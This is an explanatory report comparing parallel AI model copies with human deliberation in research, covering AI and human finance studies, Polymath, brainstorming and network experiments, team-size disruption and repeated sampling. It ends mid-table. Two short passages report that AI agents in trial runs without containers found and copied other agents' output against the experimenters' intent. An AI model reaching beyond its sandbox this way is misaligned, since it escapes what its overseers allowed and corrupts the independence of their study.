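# Parallel AI Copies and Human Deliberation: How Research Scales with More Minds

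## Two ways to add research effort

Research effort is the work of finding things out, such as forming hypotheses, running experiments, writing proofs, and checking what others have written. For most of history, an institution that wanted more of it had to add people, who divide a problem among themselves and argue over what they find. This report calls that route human deliberation. A laboratory can now also run many copies of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, at the same time. It gives each copy the problem or a piece of it and pools the results. This report calls that route parallel copies. The two are easy to confuse because both look like "more researchers" in a budget.

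Two finance studies, one with human researchers and the other with AI copies, asked whether a market had become more or less efficient over time. An efficient market is one whose prices move like a random walk. Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Nonstandard Errors*, gave 164 teams of one or two researchers this question, five others, and 720 million records of trades in a European stock-index future. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave the question to 100 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 copies of Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models, with data from a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The data and most of the other questions differ, so the estimates are not directly comparable, but the ways of working are, because Gao and Xiao adopted most of the human protocol.

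Menkveld and colleagues recruited their teams through professional channels and promised co-authorship to everyone who finished. About a third of the teams had a member with a paper in one of the top finance or economics journals, and about half included an associate or full professor. The teams had from 11 January to 23 March 2021 to choose a measure, write the code and submit a short paper. They then revised three times between May and the end of June, first after comments from two anonymous reviewers, then after reading the five best-rated papers, and finally with freedom to adopt numbers they could not have coded themselves. The organisers estimated the total labour at about 27 years.

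Gao and Xiao gave every copy the same two instruction files, one on the data and the machine, the other on the hypotheses. Nobody had to recruit the copies or offer them co-authorship. Each copy could spend up to $20 per stage, and the median first report took 53 minutes. With 12 copies running at once, the study took about 25 hours and cost $1,558, including written reviews by other AI agents and a final revision after the copies saw the five top-rated reports. Of the 153 runs launched, 150 produced usable results, two hit the budget cap and one produced nothing.

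The methods for keeping work secret also differed. Menkveld and colleagues asked their teams, in emails and on the project website, to work in "absolute secrecy". Gao and Xiao ran each agent in an isolated software container, because agents in trial runs without containers had found and copied other agents' output.

### What a copy is

A copy is one running instance of an AI model. The model itself is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training produces and every copy uses. Copies of one model differ only in their prompt (the instructions they start from), their context (the text available to them, including what they have written so far) and chance. Chance matters because a model generates text by drawing each next fragment from a range of likely ones. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) also had AI analysts work on shared data. They set the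 sampling temperature, which controls randomness, to 1.0 so that analysts with the same task would not all take the same approach.

An agent is a copy that works over many steps with tools such as a code sandbox, which is an isolated place to run programs. Anthropic defines an agent as a language model "autonomously using tools in a loop". In the market study, an agent opens the data, writes a program, runs it, reads the error message, and tries again.

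In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) argues that a person needs two or even three decades of upbringing and education before doing productive work, depending on the work, while a digital mind can be copied as soon as there is hardware to run it, and the copy is immediately as skilled as the original. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, makes the same point about automated research in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). New instances can begin with identical weights and contexts, and they can share code and experiment logs without onboarding.

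AI agents are as easy to stop as to start. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) describes operating-system tools that let an agent split into three branches, each trying a different approach. The first branch to succeed writes its changes into the shared files, and the other two exit. In *Quine* (2026), a system that runs agents as ordinary computer processes, an agent that exits frees its memory immediately. Human researchers are not hired for an afternoon and dismissed as soon as a colleague succeeds.

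Sotala also expected copies to cooperate better than people do. People in large groups have their own interests and are tempted to let others do the work, whereas minds that share one set of goals and have no self-interest could avoid that problem. This is a conjecture about how someone might build such minds, and copying alone does not guarantee that result. In Gao and Xiao's trial runs, agents with identical or nearly identical weights copied one another's output, which the experimenters did not want.

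### Three channels for sharing knowledge

Copies share knowledge through common weights, through copied context, and through messages or shared files.

The shared weights contain everything the model learned in training. A hundred copies of Sonnet 4.6 start with the same knowledge of statistics and programming languages and the same partial memory of finance papers, without any communication between them. The weights don't contain anything a copy has found out since it started. If one agent discovers on its third attempt that a column in the data is faulty, the other 99 won't know unless the discovery reaches them outside the weights, or a developer trains the model further on what its copies found so that the lesson enters the weights they all share.

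Copying context is the quickest of those other routes. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, distinguishes two ways for an agent to create a helper. An ordinary subagent gets its own instructions, a message describing the job and some standing project files, but not the conversation that led up to the job. A fork inherits the entire conversation, including everything the parent had read, tried and ruled out. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also has forks. *Capture the lifecycle* (2026) describes a child that inherits its parent's history and then runs independently.

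A fork can also skip most of the reading, because a model stores intermediate results when it processes a text, and a copy can reuse them. *ContextPipe* (2026) describes a system that takes a frozen snapshot of the parent's opening text for this purpose. The system does not attach a child whose provider, model or reasoning budget differs from the parent's, since the stored results would then be useless. A different model could still read the same text, but it would have to process it from the beginning.

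The drawback of inheriting so much is that, according to the handbook, someone who asks for a check on a piece of work may get it from a copy of the conversation that produced the work. A fresh subagent does not inherit the parent's train of thought, but it still has the same weights.

Messages and shared files are the slowest and most selective channel. In an example from Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, one agent reads a customer's full order history and sends the main agent only the summary it needs, which is 50 to 100 tokens (word fragments) long. This keeps irrelevant detail out of the main agent's context, but the main agent also misses anything the summary omits unless it asks for it.

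People have only this last channel. They talk, write papers, leave notes and share code. A shared education gives them a little of the common background that copies get from shared weights, but slowly and unevenly. Two professors of finance may have learned different methods from different teachers and read different books since. People have no counterpart to copied context. A scientist who joins a project in its second year can read the notebooks but will still lack most of what her colleagues remember. Sotala adds that people can listen and read only so fast before they stop understanding, and that they often attach different meanings to the same words. Copies of one model should misunderstand each other's words less often, since they interpret a message with the same weights that produced it.

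### More results, sooner results, better results

A laboratory that says it wants "more research" may want more findings, the same findings sooner, or findings that are more correct and more important. A way of working can achieve one of these without helping with the others.

One way to add research effort is to increase the number of researchers. If Gao and Xiao had doubled their agents to 300, they would have had about 300 reports, but not necessarily twice as many findings. Trammell compares research with ordinary production, where doubling all the inputs at least doubles the output, because one can always do the same thing twice. In research, a second copy of the same discovery is worth close to nothing. More researchers therefore help only to the extent that someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Economists usually represent the resulting loss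 with a single exponent, λ.

Latency, the time from start to result, is different from the total amount of work. The human study fitted 27 years of labour into less than six months because its teams worked in parallel. The 150 first-stage AI runs, at about 53 minutes each, add up to about 130 hours of agent time, but take roughly 11 hours with 12 running at once. On a machine that could run all 150 at once, the stage would have taken only as long as its slowest run, with no change in the number or quality of the reports.

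No machine could have cut the wait to zero, though. An agent has to write a report before a reviewer can read it, and nobody can pick the five top-rated reports until the reviews are in. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in a project that have to follow one another. Trammell gives the example of trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. Productivity will not double in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers join the effort, because someone has to identify an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times.

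Computer scientists have a formula for this limit, known as Amdahl's law, which Sotala applies to digital minds. If a fraction *f* of a job can run in parallel, then *n* processors finish it faster than one processor by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

Suppose that nine tenths of a project can run in parallel. A hundred copies then finish it about nine times as fast as one copy, and ten thousand copies not quite ten times as fast. Because the remaining tenth must be done in sequence, no number of copies can exceed a tenfold speedup. Going beyond that requires making each step faster, for instance by running every copy on quicker chips. People are at a further disadvantage here because, as Sotala points out, an organisation that adds staff gains parallel speed but no serial speed.

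The formula assumes the job's size is fixed, which is often wrong. Sotala cites a reply by the computer scientist John Gustafson, who observed that in practice the parallel part of a problem grows as people add data, while the serial part stays about the same. Extra processors may then let people solve a larger problem, or get a more detailed answer, in the same time. A laboratory with ten times as many copies might still need a month for its project but test ten times as many variants in that month.

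Better results are the hardest thing to get just by adding researchers, and much depends on whether the field has a verifier, meaning a test, scorer or proof checker that can judge a candidate result without human judgment. With a verifier, a laboratory can run a thousand attempts at a proof and have the checker reject the faulty ones, and it needs only one to pass. The question about market efficiency has no verifier. An analyst has to decide how to measure efficiency, how often to sample prices and what to treat as an outlier, and for these choices, Menkveld and colleagues write, "there simply is no right path in an absolute sense". The reviewers in both studies gave scores, but those scores are also judgments, so a reader of 150 reports still can't verify which ones to believe.

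Adding more AI copies may also fail to improve the quality of research because the copies are so alike. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, because the hundred would have shared their biases. This is a thought experiment, and he expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones. For now, copies with the same weights share blind spots as well as skills.

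Research effort can also go into revising existing papers instead of producing new ones. The human study did this in its revision stages, which lasted until 14 weeks after the first deadline and added no new papers.

### Copies that argue, people who work alone

Those revision stages were deliberation, in which participants exchange reasons and criticism and change course as a result. Before that, the 164 teams had worked as separately as any batch of copies, because the organisers told them to. Gao and Xiao's agents also worked alone at first and then revised in response to criticism. Someone therefore has to decide whether to include deliberation, for people and copies alike. In both studies the exchange was also rather limited, because written comments went one way and the recipients could not reply.

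*Avalon-M1* (2026) lists three ways to spend more computation on a problem after training: lengthen a single chain of reasoning, combine independent samples, or let parallel agents exchange intermediate results while they work. A longer chain adds sequential steps, so it takes longer. Independent samples add little waiting time, but no attempt can benefit from another. Agents that exchange results can build on one another's progress, but they spend part of their effort reading and writing messages.

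Agents can also be organized in a hierarchy. In Anthropic's research system for its Claude models, a lead agent plans the work and hands parts of it to subagents that search in parallel. Anthropic's engineers judged at the time that such systems suited tasks with many separable parts, but were a poor fit for tasks where all the agents need the same context or where many steps depend on one another, as is the case in much research.

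A fixed number of agents can be divided into teams of different sizes. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) describes experiments in which 100 agents could work as 100 individuals who never communicate, as ten teams of ten, or as a single team of 100. A university with 100 mathematicians could in principle run the same comparison, but they would have to forget the problem between rounds.

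## Human groups: the Polymath project and experiments on communication

In January 2009 Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at Cambridge, invited anyone interested to solve a research problem with him in the comments of his blog. The work was public, whereas the 164 finance teams worked in secret. Gowers called this "massively collaborative mathematics", and the first attempt became known as Polymath1. It is an unusually well-documented case of deliberation, because the participants argued mostly in writing and most of what they wrote is still online. *‘[B]ut this is blog maths and we’re free to make up conventions ...’* (Barany, 2010) uses that record to study how the group organised itself.

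### The problem and the rules

Gowers chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem, a statement about strings of digits. Among strings of length *n* that use only the digits 1, 2 and 3, a combinatorial line is a set of three strings made from a template with one or more wildcards by replacing every wildcard with 1, then with 2, then with 3. The template 1x3x gives 1131, 1232 and 1333. When *n* is 2, the nine strings fill a noughts-and-crosses board, and the lines are its three rows, three columns and one of its two diagonals. At most six of the nine squares can be filled without completing a line.

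According to the theorem, that share falls towards zero as the strings get longer, for any number of digits *k*. In *Introduction to the Polymath Project and “Density Hales-Jewett and Moser Numbers”*, Nielsen writes *c*(*n*, *k*) for the size of the largest set without a line, so the theorem is that *c*(*n*, *k*) / *k*ⁿ goes to 0 as *n* grows.

Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had already proved this in 1991 with ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of systems that change over time. Gowers wanted a combinatorial proof of the three-digit case, one that works directly with the strings. He sketched a strategy and said a good explanation of why it failed would also count as success. Even so, he thought the chances of success were "substantially less than 100%", as Nielsen reported in *The Polymath project* (2009).

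Gowers also posted twelve ground rules, which grew to fifteen after several days of comments. In the most unusual one, he asked participants to show their thinking while it was still unfinished and not to post anything that first required a calculation on paper. Mathematicians normally go away, calculate, and come back with something that holds up. Barany found that people treated this rule more as a guiding principle than a strict requirement, and that their comments fell somewhere between conversation and ordinary mathematical writing.

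The participants did not initially divide the work either. Most online collaborations split a job into pieces that people can do separately, but the participants said this one was not meant to be highly parallelizable. Everybody was supposed to follow one line of discussion and push it a little further. The polymath blog's *General polymath rules*, written for the later projects, describe the ideal comment as a "quantum of progress", which contains a real insight, possibly that some approach fails, but is small enough for others to absorb. Under these rules, participants should post once someone else could efficiently take over from them.

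### Thirty-seven days

Gowers opened the discussion on 1 February 2009, and no one replied for seven hours, according to Prospect's *Go figure*. The first replies came from Jozsef Solymosi of the University of British Columbia, an Arizona high-school teacher named Jason Dyer, and Terence Tao of UCLA (Mathematical Association of America [MAA], 2009). Within a day, six people had written 24 comments. By the end of the first week there were nearly 300 substantive comments, according to Nielsen (2009), *Update on the polymath project*.

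On the fourth day Tao started a second discussion on his own blog, about the exact values of *c*(*n*, 3) for short strings, which became a separate project with its own paper. The values for lengths one to six are 2, 6, 18, 52, 150 and 450. As a share of all strings, they fall only from 67% to 62%, which would not have been enough to convince anyone that the theorem was true.

On 10 March, Gowers announced that he was confident of a proof. By Nielsen's count, the one usually cited, 27 people wrote about 800 mathematical comments, totalling 170,000 words, in the 37 days up to then. The dates are easy to confirm, but the MAA's identical figures for comments and words come from the project's leaders, so they aren't an independent check. Other totals differ because they cover different things. Ten days after the announcement, Nielsen counted more than 1,000 mathematical comments on the two blogs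 and 23 people with a notable contribution on the project's timeline. A later analysis mapped 1,228 comments.

By then the group had gone beyond its goal. The proof worked for any number of digits and did not follow the strategy Gowers had proposed.

### How the pieces fitted together

The equal-slices measure is an example of a shareable piece of progress that came out of the discussion. The theorem is about dense sets, so one has to decide how to measure density. A template with many wildcards produces three strings with quite different mixtures of digits. The obvious measure, counting strings, gives such strings almost no weight, because most long strings contain the three digits in roughly equal numbers. The participants therefore introduced the equal-slices measure, which *A simple proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem* (2012) highlights when it retells their strategy. Under this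 measure, one first draws a mixture of digits, with every mixture equally likely, and then draws a string with that mixture.

The two-digit case has a short proof. A path starts at the string of all 1s and changes its digits to 2s one at a time, in random order, until only 2s remain, which gives *n* + 1 strings. Any two strings on the path form a line, since the later one is the earlier one with some 1s changed to 2s. A random string on a random path follows the equal-slices measure, because every number of 2s is equally likely. So if a set has equal-slices density δ, a random path contains on average δ(*n* + 1) of its members. If that average exceeds 1, some path must contain at least two members, which form a line.

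The case of three digits is much harder, and the participants used a method called density increment. They showed that a set with density δ and no line must be noticeably denser on some smaller grid of the same kind inside the large one. Repeating the argument on the smaller grid raises the density again. Density cannot exceed 1, so the process has to end, and it can only end with a line, provided that the first grid was large enough for the argument to be repeated that many times.

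The ergodic proof had not given a figure for how large *n* needs to be. The participants gave the first bound in Polymath (2009), *A new proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem*, published under their shared pseudonym. For three digits, it suffices if *n* is a tower of 2s (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height is of the order of 1/δ². A tower of height five is already a number with 19,729 digits, so nobody will use this bound for a calculation.

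For more digits the bound grows like the Ackermann function, which eventually outgrows every primitive recursive function. Primitive recursive functions are roughly those a program can compute if the number of times each loop runs is set before the loop starts. *A simple proof* later simplified the argument, and *HJ numbers revisited* (2026) claims a primitive recursive bound. Mathematicians working in the ordinary way thus kept improving on the result after the six weeks of intense public work.

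### Who did the work

Twenty-seven is a lot of people for one mathematical proof, but Gowers had hoped for dozens, and he wrote that the number instead "settled down to a handful, all of whom I knew personally". Cranshaw and Kittur, in *The polymath project* (2011), analysed the comments and found that a small percentage of the participants wrote most of them, with Gowers and Tao writing the most. Nearly everyone, however, contributed something that influenced the result, some with only a few comments, and the value of a comment did not depend on its writer's academic rank. These small contributions are the best argument for opening a project to many people, since a closed team of the six most active mathematicians would have lost the occasional remarks of the other twenty-one.

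Participation seems to be more concentrated when the problem is harder. *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, by Kloumann, Tan and colleagues, compares the research projects with "mini-polymaths", in which groups used the same format to solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A smaller group of people dominated the research discussions. The researchers also asked applied mathematics graduate students to pick out comments that participants had marked as highlights. The best algorithms did about as well as the students, and picking out highlights proved harder than telling a research discussion from an Olympiad one. Someone who joins a long discussion late therefore cannot count on recognising which earlier comments mattered.

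Gowers and Tao did much of that sorting for everyone else. Barany thinks their running assessments had a particularly strong influence on the course of the research. One participant complained good-naturedly that it was "awfully tough to keep up with a certain pair of powerhouses".

The format needed constant attention too. With more than twenty posts a day, the single list of comments soon became hard to follow. Gowers numbered the comments so that people could refer to them, even before they were written. On 24 February he wrote "Got it!" and promised the details in an hour as comment 812, unless somebody else had posted by then. When the discussion split, each new thread started at a new multiple of 100, and from the 800s on, readers could reply directly under a comment. Participants held polls about threading. Barany concludes that managing the input took a strikingly large amount of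 thought, energy and text.

The 37 days also did not include writing the paper. According to Polymath (2014), *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project*, the formal write-up took closer to six months than six weeks. The crowd shortened the search for a proof, but turning the outline into a paper was serial work and took as long as usual.

### What became of the later projects

By April 2019 there had been 15 more formal Polymath projects, according to ThatsMaths' *Massive collaboration in maths* (2019). Their record is mixed. Polymath4 looked for a fast way to find large primes without relying on chance. It published a partial result but did not beat the best known method. Polymath7, on a conjecture about heat in acute triangles, began well and then stalled, though a separate publication used some of its ideas with permission. Polymath5 contributed to Tao's 2015 solution of the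 Erdős discrepancy problem, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Doing maths on the internet*. The mini-polymaths always solved their Olympiad problem within 48 hours, which is less surprising because those problems already had known solutions.

Polymath8 was the most productive of the Polymath projects. In May 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes lie at most 70 million apart, the first finite bound proved without an unproven assumption. Zhang had not tried to make his number small, and mathematicians immediately began lowering it. Mark Lewko noticed that replacing one crude estimate reduced it to 63,374,611. Tao planned to spend a few minutes on the problem but kept coming back, because ten minutes of work could briefly give him a world record.

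Zhang's argument uses patterns of *k* whole numbers that leave room for primes. The pattern 0, 2, 6 is allowed, but 0, 2, 4 is not, because adding the same whole number to all three always gives at least one multiple of 3. Zhang showed that any allowed pattern of 3.5 million numbers contains at least two primes in infinitely many positions. The gap between those primes can't exceed the width of the pattern, so making the argument work for a smaller *k*, or finding a narrower pattern for the same *k*, improves the bound.

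This division let the participants work, in Tao's description, like a factory production line with five groups. Two groups improved different estimates of how primes are distributed. A third combined those estimates, a fourth turned the combination into a value of *k*, and a fifth turned *k* into a gap. The fifth group received only a single number from the fourth, so it could use a better *k* without knowing the deep mathematics behind it. Later a database automated the last step. The record improved daily for several weeks, and after three months it was 4,680.

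Then James Maynard, working separately, found a simpler argument that gave a bound of 600. He had changed Zhang's method, which the participants had only been optimising. With his help, the participants lowered the bound to 246 in a second phase of about eight months.

Tao drew much the same lesson from the whole series. He says in Philip Ball's article *Strength in numbers* (2014) that Polymath "hasn't turned out to be a game-changer" but works for some problems. It helps if a problem interests many mathematicians, breaks into parts that people can attack independently, and has many parts within reach of known techniques. Projects that seemed to need a genuinely new idea had not done very well. Scientific American's *Project Polymath* had raised a similar doubt about using the method on famous conjectures, because experts already know all the approaches that fail. A crowd of specialists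 can quickly pool what they know, but adding more specialists of the same kind will not supply a step that none of them knows.

The format also depended on people who gave their time without a clear claim to credit. Gowers told Inverse's *Dream Teams* that participants in an open collaboration would be in little danger of being scooped, since everyone could see where the ideas had come from. In a 2017 comment on the polymath blog, a supervisor was unsure whether to encourage a doctoral student to take part. The supervisor wrote that two people had benefited from a project's discussion and then published a paper with the same title as the project. Tao replied that the timestamps at least establish who had an idea first, though this may reassure a student looking for a job less than it would a professor.

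One offshoot of the Polymath project, described in *CrowdMath* (2026), has lasted by choosing its problems carefully. MIT PRIMES, which runs research projects for school students, launched it in 2016 with the website Art of Problem Solving. Each year's participants get a few unsolved problems, mostly in combinatorics and graph theory, that are "approachable yet research-level".

### What talk costs

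If everyone in a group of *n* people talks to everyone else, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so a group ten times as large has 110 times as many conversations. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, used this count in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to help explain what became known as Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers also need training, which takes time from the people already doing the work. Brooks said that the law oversimplified "outrageously".

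A small calculation shows how the effect arises. Suppose that a job takes 1,000 person-days and divides perfectly, but that every pair of workers must spend five person-days between them on coordination. Each worker then needs

1,000/*n* + 5(*n* − 1)/2 days.

Ten people finish the job in 122.5 days, and twenty people in 97.5. Forty people again take 122.5 days, and a hundred take 257.5, nearly all of it spent on coordination. The numbers are invented, and the assumption that every pair must talk is a strong one. Real organisations avoid the need for this by using team leaders and clear interfaces, as Polymath8 did when one group passed another only a value of *k*.

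Polymath1 reduced the work of communicating in another way, by putting every remark in one public place. Its 27 participants did not need 351 separate conversations, but they still had to read the remarks. Reading 170,000 words takes more than eleven hours at 250 words a minute, and people read mathematics more slowly than that. If each of *n* people writes one comment and reads everyone else's, the group does *n*(*n* − 1) readings, which is 702 for 27 people and 9,900 for a hundred. A shared page reduces the writing, but the total reading still grows with the square of the group's size unless most people skip most of the comments.

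Summaries let latecomers skip the earlier discussion. Nielsen compared the project with a chess game in which a large online team had played a single opponent. Latecomers could join the game easily because only the current position matters in chess, and because the player Irina Krush kept a public tree of the team's analysis. A half-finished proof has no equivalent of the current position. To compensate, the later Polymath rules included a wiki for settled results and a separate discussion thread where the full-time participants would explain to everyone else what had happened.

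Talking together in a room can also reduce the number of ideas people produce, as psychologists found by studying brainstorming. Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised the technique, claimed in the 1950s that the average person could think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Experimenters tested this by comparing real groups with "nominal" ones, in which the same number of people work alone and the experimenter pools their ideas and removes duplicates. Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe, in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (1987), reviewed 22 such experiments. In 18 of them, the people who worked alone produced more ideas. The other four found no difference, and all of those used groups of two.

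Diehl and Stroebe then ran four experiments to find out why. Two possible explanations were that people in groups let others do the work and that they feared being judged. Both played some part but could not account for most of the loss. In the last experiment, people sat in separate rooms and spoke their ideas into a microphone, while lights showed them when another member was speaking. Those who had to wait until the others had stopped produced far fewer ideas, about as few as members of an ordinary group, whether or not they could hear the others. Those who saw the same lights but could ignore them did about as well as people working alone.

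Diehl and Stroebe called this production blocking. Only one person can speak at a time, and while the others wait they may forget an idea, decide it is no longer worth saying, or stop looking for new ones. The experiments show that a group should not gather its first ideas by taking turns, but meetings may still be useful for developing a good idea, which the experiments did not measure.

People who write their ideas don't have to wait their turn to speak. Alan Dennis and Joseph Valacich, in *Computer Brainstorms* (1993), had groups type their ideas at the same time and read one another's on screen. Groups of six did about as well as six people working alone, and groups of twelve did better than twelve people working alone. Polymath participants could also write comments at the same time, and, as Prospect points out, a slow written conversation gives younger and less established participants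 time to think before they reply.

### Copying and the loss of variety

Typing removes the waiting, but people who see the same good idea still tend to follow it. David Lazer and Allan Friedman's *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007) examines this tendency in a computer simulation of 100 agents, which are simple rules in a program. Each agent holds a candidate solution made of 20 binary digits, so there are about a million possible solutions, each with a score.

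The problem is hard because each digit's contribution to the score depends on five other digits as well as itself, so a change that raises one digit's contribution can lower several others. The usual picture is a rugged landscape with many hills, where height represents the score. An agent that changes one digit at a time and keeps only improvements will climb the nearest hill and stop at the top, even if there is a much higher one elsewhere.

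In every round, each agent compares its score with the scores of the agents it is linked to. If any of them has a higher score, it copies the solution of the best one. Otherwise it changes one digit of its own solution at random and keeps the change if the score goes up. Lazer and Friedman ran the same rules on different networks, from one where each agent sees only the agents next to it to one where every agent sees all the others.

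When every agent can see all the others, they all adopt the best starting solution almost at once, and average performance jumps. But the 100 agents are now on the same hill, and when they reach its top, nobody has anything better to copy and no single change helps. In the sparse network, a good solution passes only from one neighbour to the next, so distant agents keep climbing their own hills for longer, and some of those turn out to be higher. The dense network therefore does better at first, but the sparse one ends with the better average. On a landscape with only one hill, the dense network loses this disadvantage, because every route leads to the same top and faster copying gets everyone there sooner.

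This result depends on how the agents copy each other. Daniel Barkoczi and Mirta Galesic, in *Social Learning Strategies Modify the Effect of Network Structure on Group Performance* (2016), confirmed it for agents that copy their best-performing contact. When their agents instead adopted the most common solution among their contacts, the well-connected networks did better.

People may behave differently from both kinds of agent. In *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts put people into groups of 16 to search a map for oil, where each person could see the results of three others. The groups in which information needed fewer steps to spread did better, even on maps that should have favoured slower networks. Each game had few rounds, so early agreement may have had less time to harm these groups, but the experiment still gives reason not to treat the simulation's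 result as a law about human groups.

In *How Intermittent Breaks in Interaction Improve Collective Intelligence* (2018), Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and Lazer varied the timing of contact instead of the network. They gave groups of three the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities on a map. Each person proposed a route in each of 17 rounds. The experimenters randomly assigned each group to one of three conditions, in which members saw one another's routes after every round, after every third round, or never.

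| Contact | Average quality of routes | How often a group found the best route |
|---|---|---|
| None | Lower | Often |
| Constant | High | Less often |
| Every third round | High | Often |

Constant contact helped weaker members, who could copy a good route, but it made people explore less, and groups found the shortest possible route less often. People without contact explored widely but left many poor routes unimproved. Groups with intermittent contact kept both advantages, and their routes improved most in the rounds where they saw others' work after a period alone. Stronger members also learned from weaker ones, whom they largely ignored under constant contact.

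Bernstein and colleagues also found that people can try less varied routes even when they work alone. When the software saved people's own best routes and let them reload and edit them, average quality rose and exploration fell, much as with constant contact.

Polymath1's rules discouraged people from going away to think. Kloumann and colleagues suspect that this made the collaboration less natural, since mathematicians usually spend longer periods in independent thought. Under the later rules, people were only asked to announce such absences and report back, even if they had failed. Both market studies went further and kept everyone apart until a first report was ready.

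Research groups differ greatly from three people with a map, however. The participants could tell whose route was better by comparing lengths. In research without such a measure, people may copy the most confident colleague instead of the one who is right, so the experiment's finding about how often to meet may not apply. The loss of variety is also a concern for large AI teams, whose members can read everything the others post.

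### Large and small teams in the record

Experiments last an hour or two, but Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans studied what teams had produced over decades in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (2019). They analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014 to find out whether each product was later treated as a new starting point or as an addition to earlier work.

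Their measure, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith had developed for patents, works with citations. Take a paper and look at the later papers that cite it, its references, or both. Let *i* be the number that cite the paper but none of its references, *j* the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and *k* the number that cite only the references. Then

D = (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*).

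If 60 later papers cite only the paper, 20 cite it along with its references and 20 cite only the references, D is 0.4. D is 1 when all the later papers cite only the paper, and −1 when they all cite it along with its references. Wu and colleagues call the first kind of work disruptive and the second kind developing. For software, they used an equivalent count of how projects on the code-sharing site GitHub build on earlier code.

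Disruption fell as teams grew from one member to 50, by about 70 percentiles for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. Large teams tended to build on recent, popular work, while small teams drew on older, less-known ideas. The pattern held in most fields. It also held when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes, so it does not arise only because original people like to work alone.

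This evidence is still observational. Scientists form large teams for certain jobs, such as running a particle detector or testing someone else's prediction, and when such a test succeeds, people keep citing the original prediction. Splitting a detector team of 50 into ten smaller teams would not produce ten disruptive ideas. Wu and colleagues argued that science needs both large and small teams.

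The later dispute was about the measure. Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli, in *The Disruption Index Suffers from Citation Inflation* (2025), pointed out that reference lists have grown longer. If everyone cites more, a paper that cites a given work is more likely to also cite one of its references, which raises *j*, and more papers will cite those references but not the work itself, which raises *k*. Either change lowers D, even though the work is the same. Teams have grown over the same decades. After correcting for these changes, they found that the negative relation between team size and disruption was very small, and that it became positive for teams of eight or more.

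Michael Holst and colleagues raised another objection in *Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024). They were criticising a different study, by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Funk, which used the index to argue that science as a whole was becoming less disruptive. If a database has lost a paper's reference list, *j* and *k* are both zero, and any citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Holst and colleagues attributed the reported decline to such records. The same error could affect comparisons of team size if incomplete records are more common among papers with one or two authors.

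Park, Funk and colleagues replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). They still found a significant decline when they used their critics' preferred data and exclusions. They also argued that the critics' database had nearly three times as many papers without references as the data they had originally used. This answers the objection about the decline over time but doesn't settle the one about team size, which Petersen and colleagues based on the length of reference lists rather than on missing lists.

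Wu has since narrowed his interpretation of the index. In *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited Reference* (2025), he, Yiling Lin and Linzhuo Li argue that it measures whether a paper has replaced the best-known work it cites, as light bulbs replaced candles, rather than how innovative the paper is in absolute terms. A large team's paper may score low because later authors kept citing the older work alongside it, even if the team had a new idea.

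## Independent copies: repeated sampling, voting and debate

In the brainstorming experiments, members of nominal groups worked alone and an experimenter pooled their ideas. A developer can do much the same with AI by giving one model the same problem many times, keeping the attempts apart, and looking through them afterwards. Researchers call this repeated sampling. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested how much it can improve a model's results.

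### Ten thousand attempts

Brown and colleagues gave every attempt the same prompt and relied on the sampling temperature for variety. Two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model made 10,000 attempts at each problem in four sets: school word problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics problems (MATH), proofs in the formal language Lean, and programming contests. The fifth set, SWE-bench Lite, consists of real software issues from GitHub. Each attempt at an issue is a whole session of reading and editing code, so the researchers made only 250 per issue, using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct.

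The model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt per issue. With 250 attempts per issue, at least one attempt succeeded on 56% of them, while the best single-attempt system of the time solved 43%. The 56% is the model's coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct.

Some very weak models gained the most. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of the MATH problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. But none of the Pythia models solved any programming-contest problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Repeated sampling helps only when the model has some chance of solving the problem in a single attempt.

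Several attempts by a cheap model can also cost less than one attempt by an expensive model. Five attempts per issue by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total. One attempt per issue by GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39, and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. Those are 2024 models and prices, and even then the cheaper model was not always the better choice. With the same amount of computation, the smaller Llama did better on MATH, but the larger one almost always did better on programming contests.

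### Where the power law comes from

Suppose that one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

| Attempts | *p* = 1% | *p* = 0.01% |
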